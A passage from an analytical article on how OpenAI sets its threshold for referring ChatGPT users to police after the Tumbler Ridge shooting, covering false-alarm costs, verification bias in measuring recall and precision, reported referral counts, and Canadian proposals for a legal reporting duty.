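The looser rule produces 950 more referrals, of which two identify attackers and 948 are false alarms. If the police stop every attacker they hear about, the looser rule is worth having when missing an attacker is more than 474 times as bad as reporting a harmless user. If they stop half, the ratio doubles to 948. This assumption matters here because the police had already been to the shooter's home and removed guns, so it is uncertain what a referral would have achieved.

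Many people would accept even the higher ratio of referrals to attackers to prevent the killing of eight people. But the real ratio could be 20 or 50,000, and we can't tell which from the Tumbler Ridge case. The old rule missed at least one attacker, but any rule might do that unless it refers everyone. To set a threshold, OpenAI would also need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025, because on a calibration curve this case is one positive in a bin of unknown size. If the bin held 20 accounts and only one belonged to an attacker, referring them all would have had 5% precision. If it held 20,000, precision would have been 0.005%.

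OpenAI could count those accounts from its own records. Without that count, the company's claim that it would now refer the shooter's account is little help in judging the new rule, because a rule that referred every banned user would also have referred the shooter.

### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

A lower threshold benefits potential victims but mostly harms users who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI told Global News that unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that he expects more wrongful flags. He recalled that after companies began reporting child abuse images automatically, parents got into trouble over a photo of their child in the bath, and that innocent people struggled to get off no-fly lists. People who use ChatGPT for fiction are especially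 at risk of being wrongly flagged, because a filter for violent threats has to separate role-play and fantasy from intent.

OpenAI also has milder options than calling the police. In October, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this keeps happening (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

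A ban is also milder than a police visit, but unlike a warning or a pause, it ends the conversation that provided the evidence. After OpenAI closed the account in June 2025, it could learn nothing more about the user unless it spotted the user's second account.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

To fill in a confusion matrix, OpenAI would need to know what each user would have done without a referral. The table shows what OpenAI can find out.

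| | Would have attacked | Would not have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | Known if police find clear evidence of a plan | Hard to tell from a prevented attack |
| Not referred | Known if the attack becomes public and someone links it to an account | Almost never confirmed |

The two cells in the bottom row are empty for nearly every user because police may investigate the people OpenAI refers, but nobody follows up the rest. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs, for example, when only patients with a positive test have a biopsy, and it usually makes recall look too high. Suppose OpenAI refers 50 accounts, two of which belong to attackers, and later learns from the news about one attacker it didn't refer. Its recall appears to be 2/3, or 67%. If seven others planned violence that failed, or that nobody connected with ChatGPT, the true recall is 2/10, or 20%.

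The top row has a different problem, because a referral can change the outcome it was meant to predict. Let $p$ be the share of referred users who would otherwise have attacked, and $e$ the share of those attacks that the referral prevents. The share of referred users who go on to attack is then

$$p\,(1-e).$$

If 10 of 50 referred users would have attacked and the police stop nine of them, only one attack happens. An evaluator who used later attacks as the reference label would report a precision of 2% instead of 20%. If the police stopped all ten, the measured precision would be zero. Accurate risk scores would look far too high on a calibration curve drawn from the same records, and a developer who recalibrated them to match would stop making the referrals that prevented attacks.

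For referred users, investigators' findings are a better label than later events, although an arrest doesn't prove that an attack was coming. For users who weren't referred, starting from known attackers is more practical than having independent reviewers read a random sample. Reviewers would be judging how dangerous a user looked, and attackers are so rare that even a large sample might contain none. Each time police name an attacker, OpenAI can check whether that person had an account and whether its systems had flagged it, as it did after Tumbler Ridge. Repeating this over many attacks would give a rough recall for attackers who become publicly known, but it wouldn't measure false alarms.

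### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI reported on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. With the roughly 800 million weekly users of late 2025 as the base, 200 referrals are about one for every 4 million users. The false-positive rate is therefore tiny even if every referral was a mistake, but precision could be anything from near zero to 100%.

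OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, from a Kyrgyz site citing the BBC, described a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

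No attack took place, but that would be true whether the referral prevented a killing or was a false alarm. The dates also imply that he was detained around 20 June, so this referral can't be among the 200 made between July and September. Even if both cases were clear successes from that quarter, they would show only that precision was at least about 1% (two out of 200).

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to particular statistics. Rijo notes that OpenAI will decide for itself which findings are meaningful. Readers could make a first estimate of precision from the number of accounts that reviewers considered, the share they referred and what the police found in each case.

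### A legal duty to report

Canadian politicians pressed for more than a voluntary rule. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation if OpenAI didn't change its approach quickly. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national standard for when AI companies must report users. The province has sued OpenAI in California, and in September its attorney general, Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

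The case for a legal duty is that a private company shouldn't decide alone how much danger the public must accept. Leyton-Brown agrees that society has a right to regulate this decision, even though he expects more false alarms. A duty could also require companies to use the same criterion, which would make their figures comparable.

The effect of a law on reporting would depend on its penalties. Companies already have a reason to report too much after a scandal, because a missed attacker makes the news while a needless police visit usually stays private. If the law fined them for misses but not for false alarms, then by the rule for setting thresholds, their cheapest policy would be to refer every user who posed any risk at all.

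In *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech*, Dehaas makes a similar argument against Bill C-34, the federal government's digital safety bill. He cites a study in which 99.7% of the comments that disappeared from a sample of German Facebook pages were legal. This is weak evidence about police referrals, since platforms and page owners can delete legal comments for their own reasons, but the incentive he describes would also apply to referrals.

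Bill C-34 would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that it would also require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Sharma welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November. The bill had yet to pass the House or the Senate.

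Much of the fear of surveillance in Canada concerns a separate bill that would let police demand users' data more easily, in some cases without a warrant, and make companies keep more metadata about their customers. More than 20 civil society groups asked the prime minister to intervene. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia objects to storing sensitive data on millions of people who aren't suspected of a crime. The House has approved the bill, and the Senate proposed amendments on 25 November, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). If the bill passes, police will have easier access to data about users whom a company decided not to report.
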